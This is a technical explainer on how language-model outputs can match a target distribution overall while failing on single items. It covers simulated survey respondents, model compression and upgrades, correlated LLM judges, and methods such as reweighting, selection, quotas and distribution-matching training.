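Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a similar gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each earn 7 points if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. In an earlier experiment, hundreds of people had played the game repeatedly with their neighbours in a network, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced these people with language models.

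The nine models tested cooperated at very different rates. The rest of the study used the one closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4, so part of the match comes from this selection. Like the human groups, groups of Llama agents cooperated often at first, then less, before levelling off.

The individual agents were much less like people. On a regular grid, the agents cooperated in 29% of rounds on average and people in 37%, but cooperation rates varied less between agents (standard deviation 7 percentage points) than between people (17 percentage points). The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. After cooperating, their probability of cooperating again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people.

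Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the remaining behaviour more human in some respects, but only reduced the gap from 39 points to 25. Such a simulation may be useful for estimating roughly how cooperation develops under the original rules, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if people learned more about their neighbours' choices, because that depends on how each person reacts.

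### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Researchers often simulate people to estimate a *treatment effect*, which is how much an intervention, such as a message about climate change, shifts people's answers. The effect is a difference between two groups, so only errors that differ between the groups affect the estimate.

Suppose average support for a policy is 50 out of 100 without a message and 52 with it. A simulation that gives 60 and 62 is off by 10 points in each group, but it correctly estimates the effect as 2 points. A simulation that gives 49 and 55 is off by 1 and 3 points, but it estimates the effect as 6 points, three times its real size.

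Li and Ji tested this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026), using a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort on an environmental task. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two regression methods trained on real answers.

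| | Average error per person | Average error in the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individuals' answers almost as accurately as the regressions did, but their errors in the treatment effects were about twice as large. Li and Ji measured realism mainly by the error per person rather than by a match to the population, so their result shows that even a comparison with each person's own answer can fail to reveal wrong treatment effects.

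Choosing the prompt that best predicts individual responses can make the estimated treatment effect less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts on participants who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. Showing the model examples from similar people gave the lowest error per person for all three models, but it increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of environmental action, the error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Telling the models to reason from a psychological theory reduced this error in eight of the nine combinations, but the comparison on untreated participants would not consistently have favoured that prompt.

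The problem is partly that the models linked actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. If a message changes what people believe but not what they do, such a model will tend to predict a change in both.

A simulation of people who influence one another can get the direction of an effect wrong even if it gets every individual probability right. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bias Cascade* with an example in which two people each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds and try to match in the second. Both choose at random in the first round, and person 1 repeats their own choice in the second. The intervention shows person 2 what person 1 chose.

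| | What person 2 does in the second round | Chance that the choices match |
|---|---|---|
| No information, humans | Repeats their own choice | ½ |
| No information, model | Repeats its own choice | ½ |
| Information, humans | Copies person 1 | 1 |
| Information, model | Does the opposite of person 1 | 0 |

In both the human and the simulated pair, each individual chooses 1 with probability ½ in every round, with or without the information. But the information raises the chance of a match by ½ among humans and lowers it by ½ in the simulation. The separate distributions agree but the joint distribution doesn't, as in the publisher's batch of mislabelled texts. Here, though, comparing individuals' choice rates one by one wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the difference is in how the two people's choices are related.

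Zheng and colleagues also built a benchmark, REFLEX, from 30 social experiments with known results. The best model scored 0.847 when it only had to predict the direction of an intervention's effect, but 0.453 when simulated participants had to produce the effect through their actions. Simulations with longer causal chains did worse. This fits the idea that small differences in behaviour build up, but tasks with long chains may also be harder in other ways.

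Effects can also come out roughly right without any match between individuals, as in the framing experiment with digital twins.

### Errors that cancel

Errors cancel in a count if the two kinds of mistake are equally common, even if they are otherwise unrelated. This often happens when engineers compress a language model by storing its weights less precisely to save memory. They usually check that the compressed model is about as accurate on a benchmark as the original.

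*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Across all the comparisons, the typical share of questions that switched between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy.

Two compressed versions of the same model can have similar accuracy but answer different questions correctly. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B by two methods and tested both versions on 1,000 mathematics questions. Averaged over five runs, their accuracies were 74.3% and 73.7%. But 9.1% of the questions were answered correctly only with the first method and 8.5% only with the second, so switching methods would change whether the answer was correct on more than one question in six.

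Compression turns correct multiple-choice answers wrong roughly as often as it turns wrong ones correct, and *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why. A model's correct answers lead the other options by a wider margin than its wrong answers do, so small disturbances change wrong answers more often. This offsets the fact that every changed correct answer becomes wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about a one in three chance, or slightly more, of landing on the correct option among the three remaining.

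Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If compressing the model changes 5% of its correct answers, 35 become wrong. If compression also changes 30% of the 300 wrong answers, 90 answers change, and 35 of them may well become correct. Accuracy would then still be 70%, but 70 questions would have switched between right and wrong. This balance depends on the questions, just as the complaint count depended on the month. On a test where the model gets nearly everything right, there would be few wrong answers that could become correct and offset the losses.

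Some switches between two runs happen only by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance. When they shuffled the answers between versions, this method found no changes.

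| Upgrade and subject | Change in average score | Questions that improved | Questions that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol, graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine combinations of upgrade and subject showed both improvements and losses. A company whose software depends on a particular kind of answer can therefore be worse off after an upgrade that raises the average score. Asking each question once isn't a reliable way to detect such losses. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on small open models in which comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions where performance had changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it hadn't.

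*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording questions usually changed a model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points, even though many individual answers changed.

### Errors that don't cancel

Researchers sometimes ask several models to judge the same output and take the majority vote, hoping that the judges' mistakes will cancel out. This requires the judges to make different mistakes, so adding more judges doesn't help if all of them misread the same text.

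Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most often given by 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent judges who would be equally informative is

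k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

The nine judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Only a small part of this shortfall arose because some pairs were hard for every judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

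These shared mistakes would also distort a count. More than half of the errors on pairs that every judge got wrong came from calling a pair a contradiction when it wasn't, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. Counting votes over more pairs would make the estimated share more precise but wouldn't remove this distortion.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies, so more accurate models won't necessarily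 be more independent judges.

This causes a predictable bias when one model marks another's answers. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a weaker model gets 60 of those right and the other 40 questions wrong. Both are wrong on 20 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct and reports an accuracy of 72% instead of 60%. The bias reverses when the model is better than its judge, because the judge marks some correct answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues found both patterns in real data. The bias depends on both the judge and the model it is marking, so they recommend checking each pairing against human-verified answers.

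### When the aggregate is all that matters

Matching only the aggregate is enough for some purposes. Test designers need to know how many students will get a new exam question right before they use it, and trials with real students are slow and expensive. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models take the place of a class. They used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a US national assessment, with published results for real students in grades 4, 8 and 12.

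Each simulated class had a fixed mix of four ability levels, from "below basic" to "advanced", and the researchers calculated the share of the class that answered each question correctly. The correlation between simulated and real success rates reached 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Simulating a class worked better than asking a model directly how many students would succeed.

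Models that were worse at mathematics were often better at simulating students. Gemma 2 9B solved 72% of the questions itself and reached correlations of 0.61 to 0.74 across the three grades, while Qwen2.5-32B solved 93% and reached 0.51 to 0.62. It may be hard to get realistic mistakes from a strong model, as the fifth-grade simulations also suggest. But being worse at mathematics isn't enough to make a model simulate students well, since Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% and reached only 0.42 to 0.44.

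These correlations don't depend on which wrong answers the simulated students chose, because Acquaye and colleagues marked each answer only as right or wrong. Suppose 40% of real students get a question wrong, and most of them choose option B because they forgot to carry a digit. A simulated class in which 40% choose option D and the rest answer correctly would have the same success rate. The difference doesn't matter to a designer who wants to order questions by difficulty, but a teacher who wants to know which misunderstanding to correct also needs the simulated students to make the same mistakes as real ones. A high correlation between success rates is no evidence that they do.

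Constant bias doesn't change a correlation, so a designer setting a pass mark would first need to correct the simulated success rates using results from real students.

### What different uses require

| Use | What has to be right | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many roofs in a town have solar panels | The aggregate | Hand-label a random sample from that town |
| Ranking exam questions by difficulty | The aggregate for each question | Compare with real success rates on some of the questions |
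| Estimating the average effect of a message | The difference between the group averages | Compare with effects measured in real experiments |
| Deciding which messages need a reply to a complaint | Single items | Count missed complaints and false alarms separately |
| Upgrading a model in software that relies on particular answers | Single items | Repeat the same questions many times with both versions |
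| Finding out which misunderstanding a student has | Single items | Compare the predicted wrong answer with the student's own |
| Publishing texts labelled with reading levels, in fixed proportions | Both | Measure each text, then compare the mix with the target |
| Writing a multiple-choice test with evenly spread answer positions | Both | Check each answer key, then count the positions |
| Simulating how people in a network respond to a new rule | Both, and how people react to one another | Compare group results, individual variation and reactions with human data |

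## How can the aggregate be brought to a target, and what happens to single outputs?

A user can correct the mix by reweighting or selecting outputs, setting quotas, training the model, or adjusting the final estimate. Most of these methods don't change control over single outputs, and some training weakens it. If a program can measure the property, the user can correct both the mix and the single outputs by giving each output its own target and checking the result.

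| Method | What it changes | Effect on item-level control |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The probability of each output | None |
| Selection | Which outputs the user keeps | None in the model, but each kept output fits its place |
| Quotas | The mix of requests | None |
| Training | The model's probabilities | Little change or a loss, depending on the method |
| Correcting an estimate | The final figure | None |
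| Predicting from many simulated answers | Averages and single predictions | Improvement, mostly from human data |
| Random targets with checks | Each request, and which outputs pass | Improvement |

### Reweighting

To meet a distributional constraint, Khalifa and colleagues multiply the original probability of each text by a weight that depends on its features:

P(x) = a(x) × exp(λ · φ(x))

Here a(x) is the original model's probability for the text x, φ(x) lists the text's features, and λ sets the weight of each feature. Dividing each P(x) by the sum of all of them gives probabilities. Of all the distributions that meet the constraint, the result is the closest to the original model in Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions.

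Suppose 10% of the biographies a model writes are about women, and the target is 50%. If those biographies get a weight of w and the others a weight of 1, the new share is 0.1w ÷ (0.1w + 0.9). This equals 0.5 when w = 9, so λ is ln 9, or about 2.2. The probability of every biography of a woman rises by the same factor, so if the model wrote twice as many biographies of female athletes as of female scientists before, it still does.

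Without changing the model, a user can get the same distribution by keeping every biography of a woman and a random ninth of the others. From 100 drafts, this leaves about 10 biographies of women and 10 others, so the model writes an average of five drafts for each one accepted. The accepted texts are as the model wrote them, so reweighting does not improve the model's ability to write about a woman on request.

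When there are several constraints, Khalifa and colleagues find the weights numerically. They sample a large batch of texts from the original model, calculate the weighted average of each feature, and adjust λ until the averages match the targets. In the extreme case, where every text must follow a rule, texts that break it get a relative weight of zero.

Generating texts from the new distribution is harder, because the formula applies to finished texts and a language model writes one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues trained a new model to approximate the distribution, but it fell short of the targets. The share of biographies about women rose from 7.4% to about 36%, with a target of 50%. In another experiment, with targets of 40% each for science and art, science rose from 1.5% to about 20% and art from about 11% to 32%. The formula gives the exact target for any model, so these shortfalls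 come from the training, which used a version of GPT-2.

### Selecting outputs

The one-in-nine rule requires the user to know that 10% of the model's biographies are about women. A user who believed the share was 20% would keep one in four of the other biographies, and only about 31% of the accepted biographies would be about women.

Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, describe a method that works without this knowledge. For four biographies, it has three steps:

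1. A program draws the wanted attributes at random from the target distribution, for example woman, man, man, woman.
2. The program calls the model repeatedly and labels each biography, until it has at least two of women and two of men.
3. It fills each place in the list with a random biography that has the right attribute, and discards the rest.

Because the program chooses the attributes before it reads any output, they follow the target distribution exactly, however often the model produces each one on its own. This only requires that the model sometimes produce each attribute in the target.

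For a single biography, the expected number of calls is the sum of each target share divided by the model's share:

0.5/0.1 + 0.5/0.9 ≈ 5.56

A user who knew the model's shares would need five calls. In large batches, the number of calls per text also approaches five, because the calls that the program makes to get enough biographies of women also produce more than enough biographies of men.

No exact method can be guaranteed to finish within a fixed number of calls, because a rare attribute may not appear in time. Jiang and colleagues therefore also offer versions that stop at a call limit or when the remaining error is small enough. In a simulation with eight attributes, about two calls per returned output removed most of the error.

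They also tested selection with prompts that named the wanted attribute. Before selection, the share of outputs that had the requested attribute varied greatly:

| Task | Model | Outputs with the requested attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Headshots, with 16 combinations of gender, age and race | HiDream | 97.4% |
| Photos of three people, with eight combinations of gender, age and race | HiDream | 21.9% |
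| Descriptions of patients from areas with a given level of social vulnerability | GPT-5.5 | about 35% |

Many of the group photos that missed their own request were still useful because they matched another request. Of all the photos, 62.4% showed one of the eight wanted combinations. Selection brought the mix very close to the target but took about 12 calls for each of the 50 photos returned.

Selecting patients for an exact match took about 21 calls per patient when the prompts requested a level of vulnerability. It took 1.7 calls when the prompts named a random county without mentioning vulnerability, because the four levels of vulnerability then appeared in more even shares.

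Every output the program keeps has the attribute drawn for its place if it was labeled correctly, but the model is no better at following requests. An output can be moved to another request only if the two requests are the same apart from that attribute. For example, a text about volcanoes can't fill a request for one about bees, even if its reading level is right.

Selection can't add variety within an attribute either. When the prompts named a level of vulnerability, the five most common cities accounted for 39% of the patients before selection and 42% after.

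If the labels contain errors, the user can adjust the target to allow for them. Suppose 90% of the texts labelled "hard" really are hard, but so are 20% of those labelled "easy". To get equal numbers of hard and easy texts, the user would select 43% of the texts from those labelled "hard", since 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.2 ≈ 0.5. The mix is then right, but about 16% of the texts still have the wrong label.

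### One batch or the average of many

Jiang and colleagues warn that alignment can be good on average but poor in a single dataset. Suppose many users each generate 20 biographies and choose ten. Sets with too many women and sets with too few may balance out across users, but a user whose set includes only two women can't choose five. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measure the smallest possible gap between the selection and the target, given the available outputs.

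Forcing every batch to have the exact target proportions can cause a different error. Jiang and colleagues show this with a test that measures how often face recognition software mistakes two people for the same person. Such mistakes are much more common when both people belong to the same demographic group.

If a program draws 50 faces independently from 16 equally common groups, 6.25% of the pairs will be from the same group on average. If it spreads the faces as evenly as possible, with three or four from each group, only 4.4% will be. With HiDream's images, the even spread gave an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 6.4% for independent draws. Jiang and colleagues' method, with a limit of 200 calls, gave 6.1%. (The test counts every generated image as a different person.)

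Fixing the number of texts at each level suits a publisher who needs two of each, but the number should vary if a researcher wants the batch to behave like a random sample.

### Quotas

A quota sets the mix of requests instead of the mix of accepted outputs. Liu, Khaziev and colleagues (2026) use quotas in *Beyond Individual Personas* to generate conversations between a simulated user and an assistant. They note that personas can make each conversation plausible while the collection has too many users who like to explore and too few who want a quick answer.

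The GroupPersona system labels 12 kinds of behaviour, such as politeness and persistence, in a set of reference conversations. It then sorts the conversations into about 70 to 100 groups. For each new conversation, it picks a group according to that group's share of the reference set and instructs the simulated user to match that group's behaviour.

Across four collections, GroupPersona reduced the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the reference behaviour to 0.177, compared with 0.234 for the best of seven other methods. With random groups, the divergence was 0.245, so the improvement depended on finding meaningful groups. Most of the gap remains, since two samples of the reference conversations differed by only 0.026. The comparison also favours GroupPersona, because the other methods had no access to statistics from the reference set.

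These scores describe whole collections, so they don't show how often a simulated user behaved like its assigned group.

If a model misses requests in a predictable way, changing the mix of requests can correct the mix of outputs, but it may also increase misses. Suppose a model produces the requested difficulty 60% of the time for hard questions and 90% of the time for easy ones. If half of the requests are for hard questions, only 35% of the outputs will be hard. Raising the share of requests for hard questions to 80% makes half of the outputs hard, but the share of outputs that miss their request rises from 25% to 34%.

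### Training the model to match a distribution

Training can change the model's probabilities so that outputs from separate calls follow the target without any selection. This is difficult because the target describes many outputs together, while training has to adjust the probability of each one.

Arabi and colleagues used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a program scores each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If the program scores the group as a whole and gives every answer that score, the subtraction leaves zero for every answer, so the model learns nothing.

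Their solution, the *witness advantage*, gives each answer x its own score:

2 × (q(x) − p(x))

Here q(x) is the target probability of the answer, and p(x) is the fraction of the other answers in the group that match it. Suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time, and a group of ten flips contains nine heads and one tail.

- For each head, eight of the other nine flips are heads, so the score is 2 × (0.7 − 0.89) = −0.38.
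- For the tail, none of the other nine flips is a tail, so the score is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.60.

The average score is −0.28. After GRPO subtracts it, each head has −0.10 and the tail has 0.88, so training makes tails more likely.

The size of the score matters when an outcome is rare. If GRPO used only the score's sign, with groups of 64 answers, it would keep raising the probability of an outcome with a 0.1% target until that probability reached about 1.1%.

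Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the witness advantage for about an hour on one graphics processor gave these results:

| Target distributions | Median excess TV before | Median excess TV after |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 |
| Same types, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| New types | 0.589 | 0.376 |

The first two rows leave out one type of distribution that has many rare outcomes. Rare outcomes remained a problem elsewhere too. For the coin that should land heads once in 200 flips, the probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target of 0.005.

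Supervised training on the stated probabilities was nearly as accurate on new types of distribution, with an excess TV of 0.406, but it damaged the model's other abilities much more. The model's score fell from 51.2% to 28.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and from 58.4% to 48.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With the witness advantage, the model scored 52.8% on IFEval and 58.3% on MMLU. IFEval checks single responses, so its scores suggest that supervised training weakened item-level control and that the witness advantage left it about the same.

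Arabi and colleagues also trained the model on stated opinion distributions and on drawing coloured balls from urns. This removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts of the same kinds, and 56% to 69% when the prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them. The training lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested two kinds of supervised training on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. One taught the model the target probability of each possible next token, and the other used random draws from the target as example answers. Both cut the error on new distributions by a median factor of two to four, and they performed about equally well with the same amount of training.

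Both versions made the models worse at arithmetic word problems on average. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have made the models less likely to reason at length.

Single outputs also got worse on the medical test task, in which the correct answers should be spread evenly over four positions. Training on token probabilities reduced GPT-OSS-20B's TV among usable questions from 0.166 to 0.061, but far fewer of its responses were complete multiple-choice questions.

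Training on human answers can have a similar drawback. Fine-tuned digital twins, for example, varied more but matched the people they were modeled on less well. Training can also work less well within groups than for the population as a whole. For the model that did best in Choi and colleagues' misinformation survey, the Wasserstein-1 distance from the real distribution was 0.17 overall, but 0.27 among conservatives and 0.31 among liberals. The correlation with individual scores fell from 0.37 overall to 0.17 among conservatives and 0.22 among liberals. Some of this drop is expected, because a model can't benefit from differences between political groups within a single group.

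Baldelli and colleagues point out that when the distribution is written down, a random number generator can sample from it exactly and with fewer resources than training requires. Training is more useful for requests such as naming a random city, where nobody has listed the possible answers or their probabilities.

### Correcting the estimate

A researcher who needs only a population average can leave the outputs alone and correct the average. *Prediction-powered inference* does this with a small sample of people whose real answers are known. Choi and colleagues used this version:

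corrected average = real average in the sample + λ × (simulated average for everyone else − simulated average in the sample)

Suppose the simulated answers average 62 for the people in the sample and 60 for everyone else, while the real answers in the sample average 55. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 55 + (60 − 62) = 53. Subtracting the sample's average error of 7 (62 − 55) from the simulated average of 60 gives the same result.

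In practice, λ depends on how strongly the simulated and real answers are correlated across people in the sample. If they are uncorrelated, λ is about 0 and the corrected average is just the average of the sample's real answers.

Choi and colleagues applied the correction to the average ratings of false and true claims, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Source of the ratings | False claims, before | False claims, after | True claims, before | True claims, after |
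|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2.04 | | 3.13 | |
| Persona only, all claims in one prompt | 1.77 | 2.12 | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| Persona only, one claim per prompt | 2.01 | 2.12 | 2.98 | 3.08 |
| Five examples, all claims in one prompt | 2.06 | 2.11 | 3.28 | 3.09 |
| Five examples, one claim per prompt | 2.02 | 2.11 | 3.13 | 3.07 |

The correction helped the least accurate simulation most and made the most accurate one worse. All four simulations ended up with almost the same averages, which suggests that the corrected figures came mainly from the 74 people in the sample.

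The correction also fails for a model fine-tuned on the same sample. If the model has memorised those people's answers, its error on them is zero, so the correction changes nothing. For one fine-tuned model, the correction moved the average for false claims only from 1.57 to 1.58, far from the real average of 2.04.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't change any individual answer. In the example, the researcher could also subtract 7 from every simulated answer. This would reduce the errors caused by a constant bias, but it wouldn't help distinguish one person from another.

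### Correcting averages and individual predictions

In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) correct predictions of both average and individual answers. They leave the language models unchanged and train a separate predictor on human answers. To predict the average answer to a new question, the predictor takes the question and GPT-4o's answers under 50 personas. To predict one person's answer, it takes the question, a description of the person and one answer from each of eight language models.

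Keeping all the answers can help because their spread may contain information that their average doesn't. If half of the simulated answers are 1 and half are 5, the average is 3, the same as if every answer were 3. A predictor given the separate answers can learn that people respond differently to questions that produce these two patterns.

The table shows the average absolute error, which is comparable only within a row. EEDI is a set of mathematics questions for school students, and the other two datasets are surveys.

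| Dataset and prediction | GPT-4o, uncorrected | Predictor without simulated answers | Predictor with simulated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, question averages | 62.0 | 67.4 | 34.7 |
| OpinionQA, question averages | 62.1 | 46.8 | 30.5 |
| EEDI, question averages | 61.7 | 38.4 | 25.6 |
| Twin-2K-500, individual answers | 58.5 | 47.6 | 44.2 |
| OpinionQA, individual answers | 89.0 | 68.5 | 65.3 |
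| EEDI, averages for similar students | 34.5 | 10.5 | 10.1 |

The errors fell by 44% to 59% for question averages. For individual answers in the two surveys, they fell by 24% and 27%. On EEDI, Jiang and Liu grouped students with similar profiles and predicted each group's average answer, so the 71% fall there applies to groups rather than individuals.

Simulated answers were valuable for predicting question averages but added little for individuals. The predictor without them achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in predicting individual answers on Twin-2K-500, and 86% on OpinionQA. It can learn from other people's answers to the same question, as the ridge regression on digital twin data did.

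Better predictions also don't guarantee the right distribution. Jiang and Liu train the predictor to minimise squared error, which favours predictions that vary less than real answers. On four example questions with seven options, the distribution of predictions was 0.5 to 1 step away from the distribution of real answers, although closer than when the predictor saw only the average of the simulated answers.

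### Random targets and a check on every output

As with the answer positions in the medical test, an ordinary program can handle the randomness for any measurable property, such as a reading level or a coat colour, and leave the model to write to one target at a time:

1. The program draws a target for each output, or shuffles a list with the exact counts that the user wants.
2. It puts each target in a separate prompt.
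3. It measures each output and compares it with that output's own target.
4. If the output misses, the program requests a new one or has the model edit it, as in the measure-and-edit loop for reading levels.

If every output hits its target, the aggregate matches its target too. Jiang and colleagues note that if prompts were perfectly reliable, random requests alone would match the target distribution. HiDream came close to perfect reliability on headshots, with 97.4% matching their prompts.

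The program must keep the original target when it retries. Suppose a publisher orders equal numbers of texts at three levels, and the model hits the middle level 90% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. If the program discards the misses without replacing them, the remaining texts will be 20%, 60% and 20% at the three levels. Retrying each text until it hits its target gives the correct third at each level and takes an average of 2.6 attempts per text.

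A limit on attempts makes the amount of computation predictable. If the program stops after five attempts and keeps the fifth text even when it misses, about 11% of the texts will have the wrong level. By the coupling inequality, the total variation distance between the requested and realised mixes is then at most about 0.11.

Retries also give an unreliable check more chances to accept a miss. Suppose a check accepts every hit and 10% of misses. If the model hits the target 90% of the time, about 1% of the accepted texts will be misses. If it hits only 30% of the time, 19% will be. A sample of accepted texts is therefore worth testing with a different measure or a human judge.

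When each text has several target properties, the program should draw the whole combination at once, because matching the target share of each property doesn't guarantee that the combinations occur as often as they should.

Researchers usually can't run this check on simulated respondents, because the real answers are what they want to find out. If they know how answers are distributed among similar people, they can draw each persona's answer from that distribution. This gives the right mix of answers but makes individual predictions less accurate.
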